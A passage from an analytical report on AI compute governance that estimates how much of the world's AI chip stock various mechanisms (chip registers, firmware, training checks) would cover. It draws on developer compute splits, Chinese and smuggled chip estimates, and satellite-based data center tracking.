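The running stock is the more consistent denominator because the five estimates describe running chips. If installation takes one quarter, the five developers had about 38% of that stock. A two-quarter lag would shrink the stock to 12 million, which would raise the share to 51% if the five estimates stayed the same. The increase would be smaller because the Google and Meta estimates would also fall.

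The same five developers had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. World compute roughly tripled in 2025, which implies that their share of all chips sold was about 22% at the end of 2024. A denominator limited to these developers is therefore growing faster than the world total.

### Research and inference

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. Other evidence is consistent with a somewhat larger R&D share. Epoch AI has elsewhere put inference at 40% of OpenAI's compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that inference costs quadrupled in 2025. OpenAI reportedly spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so its 2025 spending would be $7.2 billion, or 44% of that year's cloud bill.

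Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, describes leaked accounts in which $10.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending went to Microsoft. If all of that money paid for compute, R&D made up about 65% of the compute bill. An even split between R&D and inference is a reasonable estimate, but it may understate R&D's share.

In 2024, OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute, of which about $5 billion, or 74%, went to R&D. For that estimate, Epoch AI counted $2 billion for research compute because reports gave $1 billion spread over "multiple years", which it assumed meant two years.

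Anthropic has since published its own accounts in the prospectus for its planned public share sale. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) dates the filing to October 26, 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers, compared with at most 44% a year earlier. Training, research and internal use took at least 66%, compared with at least about 52% a year earlier.

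On these estimates, OpenAI's R&D share fell from 74% in 2024 to about half in 2025, while Anthropic's probably rose between early 2025 and early 2026. So a training-only denominator based on last year's accounts could be badly out of date. Anthropic says it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the division is more between accounting categories than between separate machines.

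Final training runs, the ones that produce released models, use less than half of R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared spending on these runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. Final runs probably accounted for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments often leave chips idle between jobs.

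### A training-only denominator

The developer estimates and spending figures allow a rough total for the compute used in research and training at the end of 2025:

| Developer | All uses, millions of H100e | Assumed R&D share | R&D, millions of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 50% | 0.87 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 63% | 1.00 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 60% | 0.71 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
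| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 50% | 0.31 |
| Total | 6.13 | 55% | 3.39 |

The total is about 17% of all the compute sold, or 21% of the running stock. It rests on several assumptions:

- A dollar buys the same amount of compute for research as for inference, so shares of spending are also shares of H100-equivalents.
- The division at the end of December matched the average for the period behind each figure.
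- Anthropic's 60% lies between its minimum shares for the first halves of 2025 and 2026.
- DeepMind used a million H100-equivalents for R&D. Epoch AI infers this order of magnitude from Google's spending and calls the evidence weak. SemiAnalysis' estimate that 40% of Google's compute went to DeepMind training would imply about 1.4 million.
- Meta and SpaceXAI divided their compute as OpenAI did, for lack of better evidence.
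- Nobody else's training matters. This leaves out every Chinese developer, including DeepSeek.

The total would fall to 2.5 million H100-equivalents if each of the five developers had an R&D share of 40%, and rise to 4.3 million if each had a share of 70%.

Counting only final training runs would make the denominator far smaller. If they took 9.6% of R&D compute, as at OpenAI, they would account for about 330,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 2% of all compute sold. But that is a yearly average, and it would be the same if all the R&D chips worked on final runs for 35 days and on other work for the rest of the year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months to train GPT-4.5. OpenAI's whole fleet was equivalent to about 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, so this single run would have used about a tenth to a quarter of it.

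Final runs matter for estimating how much compute an evader needs. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns which ideas work could reproduce a model for a fraction of its full development cost. An evader might likewise need only enough uncovered compute for the last run. MiniMax's high final-run share fits the idea that followers can skip experiments, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to tell.

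The training-only denominator is a very poor measure of evasion. Suppose a mechanism covers every chip these five developers use and no others. It covers 31% of all compute sold but 100% of the training-only denominator. The training-only figure leaves out the nearly 14 million H100-equivalents outside the mechanism.

About 4 million of those were probably still awaiting installation. According to Epoch AI, likely uses of the rest include work by smaller language-model developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), image and video generation, and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Recommenders used about half of Meta's running compute, or some 800,000 H100-equivalents. Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs at a time, so not all of that compute is used for inference.

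The switchable total is therefore between 3.4 million H100-equivalents, the number already in use for R&D, and 16 million, the total running. Narrowing this range would require surveying the networks and contracts at each site.

### Chips sold for inference

Many chips designed for inference can also train models, which makes it harder to remove them from a count of training compute. Training takes more memory than inference, about 16 bytes per parameter compared with one or two. It also requires software for the backward pass and links between chips.

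| Chip | Why it suits inference | Can it train? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Fast memory, slow arithmetic | Yes, at about 15% of an H100's rated speed |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Meant for processing prompts | Probably, if its links and software allow |
| Nvidia L40 | Cheap, 48 GB of graphics memory | Small models easily, large ones only with difficulty |
| Groq's first chip | Very fast memory on the chip itself | Doubtful, with only 0.23 GB of memory |
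| Etched's Sohu | Circuits for one type of AI model | Doubtful |

The H20 meets every requirement except speed. The 1.5 million H20s in Epoch AI's sales database could still complete five simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days at the same 30% utilization.

The 950PR has slow memory, but its arithmetic is also slow, so memory speed alone is not a good reason to exclude it. It can perform 625 8-bit operations for every byte it reads, while an H100 can perform about 590. Both chips must therefore reuse data about as often to keep their arithmetic units busy, so by this measure the 950PR is no worse suited to training than an H100.

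Groq's chip is much closer to useless for training. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which about 300 of the chips can hold. Training the same model would take about 4,900 chips just to hold the 16 bytes needed for each parameter. MIRI judges that chips like Groq's and Sohu would probably be inefficient at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, if they worked at all. It adds that a determined government might still manage to use them.

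MIRI distinguishes chips specialized for inference from chips deliberately designed to be incapable of training. The second kind would be easier to govern under an agreement that limits training. Monitoring large data centers gives a cheater a reason to spread a training run over many small sites. If the chips couldn't train models, inspectors would have much less reason to search the small sites.

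A chip that could run models but not train them would be difficult to design, because the backward pass in training consists largely of the same matrix multiplications as running a model. Leaving out a few circuits probably wouldn't be enough. The chip might have to block any model whose weights lacked an approved signature, for example, and its owner would have an incentive to defeat the check.

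### Inference inside training

Even a chip limited to running models could contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, some chips generate a model's attempts at a task, a program scores them, and other chips use the scores to update the weights. The generating chips then load the new weights and start again. They do inference, and they need far less communication than chips that split a training step between them.

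In a training run that generates its own tokens, generation's share of the compute depends heavily on whether it is measured in operations or time. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations if the run uses every token once. But by Pluralis' figure, generation often takes more than 90% of the run's time, because memory limits its speed.

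These figures imply that the training phase performs about 27 times as many operations per hour as generation. If the training phase reaches 30% utilization, the whole run averages about 4%. Denain and Wu assume similarly low utilization for reinforcement learning, though their article gives a range of 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. They assume 15% to 35% for ordinary training.

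Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so the share for a whole model has to be estimated. For OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, announced in 2024 and early 2025, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training took 1% to 30% as many operations as the underlying model. The table counts all of the additional training as reinforcement learning and uses an assumed 30% utilization for the underlying model.

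| Additional training, relative to the underlying model | Generation's share of all operations | Generation's share of all chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 6% |
| 30% | 6% | 62% |

These shares are scenarios for older models, and a 2026 model could well fall outside them if its developer used more reinforcement learning. In the bottom row, generation accounts for only 6% of the operations that would count toward a legal threshold such as 10^26, but it takes up most of the chip time. An inspector who classified chips by what they were doing could therefore count more than half of a training run's chip time as inference.

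Inference for customers can also produce training data. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. The exchanges would contain 26 billion tokens if they averaged 2,000 each, about 2% of the text used to train Covenant-72B. Anthropic's chips generated this text, presumably as part of serving customers, so a limit on MiniMax's own chips would not have covered that computation.

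AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, make training and inference compute even harder to separate. An agent writing code for the next model uses inference compute for research. Anthropic's R&D costs include its internal use of Claude, so the 66% for training, research and internal use contains an undisclosed amount of inference.

### Matching the denominator to the mechanism

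| Mechanism | Suitable denominator |
|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | All AI chips, whatever they are running |
| Checks that no large training run is under way | All chips that could join one before the next check |
| Reporting of large training runs | Operations performed in training during the reporting period |
| Rules for named developers | All compute those developers use, including rented chips |
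| Limits on deployed models or agents | Compute used for inference, including internal use |
| A ban on chips able to train | All AI chips, with inference-only chips counted as covered |

Checks against hidden training need a stated time window, because the right denominator depends on how long a switch from inference to training could go unnoticed. Under continuous monitoring, inspectors could see a switch within hours, so chips that would take a month to connect for training would hardly matter. If inspectors visit only every three months, the denominator should include those chips and perhaps some still in storage. Until someone has surveyed the sites, the safer denominator for these checks is the whole stock of AI chips, with the compute now used for training reported beside it.

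## Chinese-designed, smuggled and unlocated chips

A count of all AI chips has to include those that a US-led mechanism would probably miss. Chinese companies design some of them, and smugglers have brought others into China. Many more are at sites that outside researchers have not identified, though a government may still be able to reach them. Sales data provide little information about where any of these chips are, and even the number of Chinese-designed chips sold is uncertain.

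### Chinese-designed chips

Epoch AI bases its count of Huawei's Ascend chips on outside estimates. For 2024, most of these put shipments of the 910B at 400,000 to 450,000, though the Financial Times reported 200,000. Epoch AI chooses a number of units for each chip model and multiplies it by that model's rated performance. It repeats the calculation many times, drawing each input at random from a range, to produce an interval.

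| Year | 910B chips | 910C chips | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 400,000 | 50,000 | 180,000 | 130,000–240,000 |
| 2025 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 | 450,000–620,000 |

The two years add up to 710,000 H100-equivalents, about 3.5% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The 2025 figure is the less certain of the two. Analysts at Bernstein expected 350,000 chips of each model that year, equal to about 390,000 H100s, which is below Epoch AI's interval. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Ascends, equal to at most 158,000 H100s, is much further below it.

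The Commerce and Epoch AI figures could both be right if Commerce counted only chips made entirely in China, because Huawei was also using a stockpile of logic dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projected that this stockpile would run out within nine months. The denominator of a coverage measure should include all the chips, wherever their dies were made.

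Cambricon's roughly 135,000 Siyuan 590s over the two years add 35,000 to 47,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the rating used. Epoch AI's count of 25,000 chips for 2024 is consistent with separate data on Cambricon's revenue. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 of those chips, or 80%, and Cambricon's largest customer, widely assumed to be ByteDance, supplied 79% of its revenue that year.

Epoch AI's sales database leaves out the other Chinese designers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts them from company reports and other estimates, some of which stop in mid-2025:

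| Designer | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 62,000 | 12,100 |
| Total | 1,025,000 | 160,000 |

These companies would add about 5% to the world's chip count but less than 1% to its computing performance. ChinaTalk estimates 904,000 H100-equivalents for all Chinese designers, including Huawei, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million.

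A mechanism built into all other chips could therefore have covered at most about 95.5% of the performance sold by the end of 2025. If Commerce's figure for Huawei were right, the ceiling would be only slightly higher, at about 97%, but the uncovered amount would fall from roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents to 530,000. Huawei's expected 2026 output would more than double the stock of Huawei chips.

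### Estimates of smuggling

Chip smuggling leaves no public records, so estimates rely on sellers' claims, journalism and criminal cases. In a June 2025 working paper published with the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000 (CNAS, 2025).

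The model multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells in a year. According to Epoch AI, which reuses the inputs, the likely ranges are 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which multiply to about 118,000 chips a year, close to the published median. Most of the uncertainty comes from sales per seller, where the top of the range is 59 times the bottom.

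For comparison, CNAS also used online listings, which implied that sellers had about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024. This figure is based on the listings that stated their stock, which averaged around 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. A seller can advertise chips it does not have, and several sellers can advertise the same ones.

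Two later estimates extend to 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

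The CNAS figure is lower in H100-equivalents than in chips because about a third of the chips in its model are A100s. ChinaTalk treats all 140,000 chips as H100s, so on CNAS's assumptions its total is probably nearly 40,000 too high.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS result, and half of Epoch AI's method borrows the CNAS model of sellers. The other half, which Epoch AI calls the diversion side, works from chips that went missing outside China:

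smuggled compute = alleged diversions × fraction that reached China ÷ fraction detected

The smuggling allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected, so Epoch AI assumes 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the true total would be 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%.

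Epoch AI's final range is probably too narrow. Its diversion-side model gives 180,000 to 1.6 million, and its seller-side model gives 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two, so the low end of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than the low end of either model. This narrowing is justified if the two models' errors are independent, but both models use some of the same cases and news reports. A range from 180,000 to 2.3 million would be more cautious.

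### The cases behind the estimates

Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged diversions. In the larger one, US prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a pass-through company. Epoch AI converts that to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The only specific value the indictment gives for servers reaching China is $510 million, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went there. News of the case led ChinaTalk to raise its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

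The other large case, involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, has not led to an indictment. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. If all the missing 50,000, mostly Blackwells, went to China, they would have added computing power equal to 111,000 H100s there. Some might instead be in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit.

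The best-documented case is far smaller. According to a plea deal, a company called Hao Global sent 1,776 H100s that probably reached China. Inspections have not always prevented diversion. One broker's $120 million order for about 2,400 chips was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia's staff, but Epoch AI still lists it as diverted.

Customs records can offer evidence of smuggling even when no one is caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the Supermicro case's price of about $17,700 each. But some of the servers may not have contained AI chips, and such a gap can arise without smuggling when goods pass through a third port, because the two countries may record the route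 differently.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, combined Chinese government records with trade and corporate data to find likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips. One was direct acquisition by Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026. This evidence helps identify buyers, but it is not enough to count the chips because many buyers leave no public record.

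### Smuggled chips in the coverage formula

World sales totals already include smuggled Nvidia chips, but the records place them in the wrong country. Smuggling therefore reduces the compute covered by any mechanism that depends on knowing where chips are, without changing the global total used to calculate the share.

Suppose a register lists 12 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents as covered, all outside China. Apparent coverage is 60%. If 660,000 of the listed H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, true coverage is 11.34 ÷ 20, or 56.7%. Adding the smuggled chips to the denominator would count them twice and give 54.9%. With Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggling, true coverage would be 58.6% and 52%, respectively.

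### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate includes Huawei's chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips that mainland customers bought legally, but not smuggled chips or computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Later that month, Epoch AI added smuggled Nvidia chips to its ownership data and corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. The correction would raise China's share slightly.

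The next table recalculates the share step by step. It uses ChinaTalk's estimates for legal purchases (460,000 H100-equivalents, almost half from H20s), smaller Chinese designers, and rented compute. The other estimates are from Epoch AI.

| What counts as China's | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases, Huawei and Cambricon | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Plus smaller Chinese designers | 1.4 million | 7% |
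| Plus smuggled chips | 2.0 million | 10% |
| Plus compute rented abroad | 3.1 million | 15% |

Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, published in October 2026, agrees with the third row. By this estimate, about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including China's own chips, and 72% in the United States.

An official Chinese total is less helpful. A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article cites a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if it is for 8-bit operations.

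The last row of the table is the most uncertain. ChinaTalk lists known projects, gives each a range, and multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered projects, arriving at about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The biggest variable is a ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. Location checks could cover these chips, but a rule about who uses them would miss them unless cloud companies identified their customers.

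A Chinese developer can run a whole training job inside one rented foreign data center, so that the chips exchange data locally and only instructions, training data and results cross the border. ChinaTalk's objection that long-distance data delays may rule out large training runs on rented compute is therefore weak.

US policy could change China's share faster than any correction to the estimates. CFR considers what would happen if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026. Those chips would more than double the 2 million H100-equivalents in the third row. However, a mechanism attached to new exports could cover these H200s, unlike Ascends or smuggled chips.

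### Finding data centers from satellite images

Sales records cannot show where a chip ended up, so Epoch AI also looks for data centers. *AI data centers* reports that Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. By December 3 the estimate had reached 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, according to Epoch AI's description of its method. The database probably includes most of the sites that have set size records since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, so the missing sites are mainly smaller ones.

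A large AI data center has features that a warehouse lacks: rows of cooling units, backup generators and usually an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, then estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of similar products. The capacity of the site follows in two steps:

computing equipment's power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

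number of chips = computing equipment's power ÷ power per chip, including its share of other equipment

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts saw seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

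Permits can also show the number and size of a site's diesel generators, which need approval for their exhaust. Some companies install much less backup power than a site uses, so Epoch AI compares several kinds of evidence. Six sources put the total power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147.

Most results are less certain than the Omaha one. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

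China is hard to cover with this method. Local governments in the United States often put permits online, but practices elsewhere vary widely, and buildings in China often hide the substation. Epoch AI partly compensates by including smaller sites abroad than in the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, citing limited coverage and the opacity of China's computing infrastructure, and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters.

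### The Horinger site

Analysts have closely followed Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, all in Ascend 910B and 910C chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee.

| Date | Building that starts up | Site total, H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
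|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 (projected) | Building 2 | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 | 141,000 | 351 MW |

The dates depend on small clues. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves a colored smear in the image. These smears helped show that Buildings 1, 4 and 5 were running. In March 2026 analysts saw water vapor above Building 1 but none above Building 4, where a crane was still at work, so they did not yet count Building 4.

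Images cannot show which chips a building contains. The estimate for Horinger is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2, because Ascend chips do less computation for the same power. If the same buildings held smuggled Blackwells, 170 megawatts could run about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the Horinger area. If all the racks were in use, the estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

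Even this large site's 81,000 H100-equivalents equal only 11% of the Huawei Ascend compute sold by the end of 2025, and a smaller share of today's total. Most of the other Ascends may be in ordinary server rooms or in data centers that nobody outside China has connected with Huawei.

### Unlocated and ungoverned compute

Epoch AI's central estimate is that outside researchers cannot locate 54% of the world's AI compute. Much of it is probably at ordinary commercial sites. The database generally excludes data centers that opened before 2024, and many smaller sites go unnoticed. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside.

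The owners know where these chips are, and a government with authority over the owners can ask them. Five US technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share still holds, at least 25% of the world's compute belongs to those five companies and is missing from the database, even if they own every site in it. A US reporting law could cover that compute without satellite images. Researchers can follow construction at Horinger building by building, but the United States has no authority to inspect the chips there.

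The located share therefore shouldn't serve as a coverage share, or as an upper limit on one. Its main use for governance is to check what owners declare. If an owner declared 20,000 H100-equivalents of Ascends at a site with cooling for 170 megawatts of computing equipment, the mismatch would be larger than the method's usual errors could produce, and inspectors would have a reason to visit.

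## One stock of chips counted in several ways

The effect of a denominator is easiest to see when only the counting changes and the chips and mechanism stay the same. This section uses two hypothetical mechanisms. The Blackwell mechanism is in every Nvidia B200 and B300 and in no other chip. The firmware mechanism is an update that reaches every accelerator from a US designer, except those smuggled into China.

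### The stock

The table below takes the earlier chip totals for each designer and breaks them down by model. The counts come from the January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's sales database and stop in the fall of 2025 for Nvidia, Google and AMD. The results therefore describe late 2025 and understate Blackwell's share today. Epoch AI has since updated the database, most recently on November 24, 2026.

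The database combines the H100 and H200, but converting the counts to memory requires separating them because the H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the H100 has 80. Epoch AI estimates that the H200 made up roughly 5%, 25%, 55% and 85% of their combined sales in the four quarters from April 2024 to March 2025. Applying those shares, and treating all later sales as H200s, gives 1.26 million H200s, close to the 1.3 million that Epoch AI infers from reports about inventory and export limits.

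Epoch AI lists 192 gigabytes of memory for the B200 and 288 for the B300. According to its notes on its sales data, Trainium2 has 96 gigabytes and the Siyuan 590 has 80. The 910B is assigned half the memory of the 910C because the 910C combines two 910B dies. The other capacities are the makers' published ratings.

The last column shows whether a chip normally belongs to a scale-up group of at least 64 chips. It uses the earlier assumptions about Blackwells and 910Cs, and counts every Trainium2 as part of a group of 64.

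| Chip | Units, millions | H100e per chip | H100e, millions | HBM per chip, GB | HBM, million GB | Large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 80 | 72 | No |
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 80 | 19 | No |
| Nvidia H100 | 3.04 | 1.00 | 3.04 | 80 | 244 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 141 | 178 | No |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.50 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 96 | 144 | No |
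| Nvidia B200 | 1.60 | 2.53 | 4.05 | 192 | 308 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | 0.94 | 2.53 | 2.37 | 288 | 270 | Yes |
| Google TPU v4i and v4 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 8 and 32 | 9 | Yes |
| Google TPU v5e | 2.36 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 16 | 38 | Yes |
| Google TPU v5p | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 95 | 63 | Yes |
| Google TPU v6e | 2.26 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 32 | 72 | Yes |
| Google TPU v7 | 0.08 | 2.33 | 0.19 | 192 | 15 | Yes |
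| Amazon Trainium1 and Inferentia | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 32 | 32 | No |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.40 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 96 | 134 | Yes |
| AMD MI250X and MI300A | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 128 | 20 | No |
| AMD MI300X | 0.50 | 1.32 | 0.66 | 192 | 96 | No |
| AMD MI325X | 0.08 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 256 | 20 | No |
| AMD MI350X and MI355X | 0.05 | 2.38 | 0.13 | 288 | 15 | No |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 64 | 38 | No |
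| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 128 | 83 | Yes |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 80 | 11 | No |
| Total | 19.71 | 0.88 | 17.38 | 95 | 1,881 | |

The counts of units and H100-equivalents are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. The split between H100s and H200s, the memory totals and all the coverage shares below are calculations from those estimates, and no source has published them. The memory total of 1.88 billion gigabytes is within the range of 1.7 to 2.5 billion implied by Epoch AI's figure for memory bandwidth.

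### The Blackwell mechanism

The mechanism covers 1.60 million B200s and 0.94 million B300s, or 2.54 million chips. Together they hold 577 million gigabytes of HBM and are equivalent to 6.41 million H100s. Dividing each figure by the corresponding global total gives the coverage share for that measure.

| Denominator | Covered | All | Coverage share | Uncovered, millions of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
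| Chips | 2.54 million | 19.71 million | 12.9% | 11.0 |
| HBM | 577 million GB | 1,881 million GB | 30.7% | 11.0 |
| Performance | 6.41 million H100e | 17.38 million H100e | 36.9% | 11.0 |
| Performance, large groups only | 6.41 million H100e | 10.96 million H100e | 58.5% | 4.5 |

The same chips are uncovered in each of the first three rows, although one share is almost three times another. The last row shows fewer uncovered chips only because its denominator omits another 6.4 million H100-equivalents, none of which are covered.

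The share measured by memory bandwidth is close to the share measured by memory capacity. At 8 terabytes per second each, the Blackwells supply 20.3 million terabytes per second, or 29% of the 70 million that Epoch AI estimates for all AI chips shipped since 2022. The true share is higher if that total includes the last weeks of 2025, because the Blackwell count stops in October.

These shares depend heavily on whether the stock includes Google's and Amazon's custom chips. If it consisted only of Nvidia's H100s, H200s, H20s and Blackwells plus Huawei's Ascends, coverage would be 26% by count, 46% by memory and 55% by performance. Including the other 10.1 million chips in the full stock, which average only 0.57 H100-equivalents each, cuts the share by count in half and the share by performance by a third. Counting only the chips that feature in export-control debates would therefore greatly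 overstate the mechanism's worldwide coverage.

The large-group share also depends on how many Blackwells are in racks. DIGITIMES reports that the largest cloud companies were installing nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks a week, a rate Nvidia disclosed for the spring of 2025. Thirteen weeks at that rate would take about 936,000 chips, and the database has 651,000 Blackwells for the whole second quarter, so racks could account for nearly all of them. The rate may have been a short peak, or the database may undercount Blackwells. If a tenth of the Blackwells in the database were in eight-chip servers instead, the large-group share would fall from 58.5% to 55.9%. If Amazon had joined none of its Trainium2s into groups of 64, the share would rise to 64%.

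### The firmware mechanism

Chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD total 18.33 million units, equivalent to 16.63 million H100s, with 1,749 million gigabytes of HBM. The mechanism does not cover smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI's median estimate is 663,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Nobody knows which models were smuggled, but if all were H100s, they would be 663,000 chips with 53 million gigabytes of HBM. Subtracting these amounts from the totals gives the covered amounts in the table.

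| Denominator | Covered | All | Coverage share | Uncovered, millions of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 17.66 million | 19.71 million | 89.6% | 1.4 |
| HBM | 1,696 million GB | 1,881 million GB | 90.1% | 1.4 |
| Performance | 15.97 million H100e | 17.38 million H100e | 91.9% | 1.4 |
| Performance, large groups only | 10.46 million H100e | 10.96 million H100e | 95.4% | 0.5 |

The uncovered 1.4 million H100-equivalents are split almost equally between Huawei's chips (0.71 million) and smuggled ones (0.66 million), with a small number from Cambricon. If the smuggled chips were all Blackwells instead of H100s, they would number only about 262,000, and the covered share by chip count would rise to 91.6%. If those Blackwells were all in racks, the large-group share would fall to 89.4%.

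The results depend on the generous assumption that owners in China install the firmware on chips they bought legally. If nobody installed it on the A800s, H800s and H20s sold there, the uncovered amount would rise by only 0.38 million H100-equivalents, to 1.8 million. But coverage would fall to 80.8% by count and 81.5% by memory, while coverage by performance would still be 89.7%. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three shares would grow from about 2 percentage points to 9. Most of the difference comes from the H20, which has a large memory but slow arithmetic.

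### Why the results agree or disagree

When a mechanism covers some chips fully and the rest not at all, the earlier covariance formula reduces to two quantities:

weighted share = c ÷ (c + (1 − c) × r)

where c is the share of chips covered, and r is the average weight of an uncovered chip divided by the average weight of a covered one. The further r falls below 1, the more the weighted share exceeds c.

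An average Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100s and an average chip outside the mechanism as 0.64, so r is 0.25. With c at 0.129, the formula gives the 36.9% in the table. For memory, the averages are 227 and 76 gigabytes, so r is 0.33 and the share is 30.7%.

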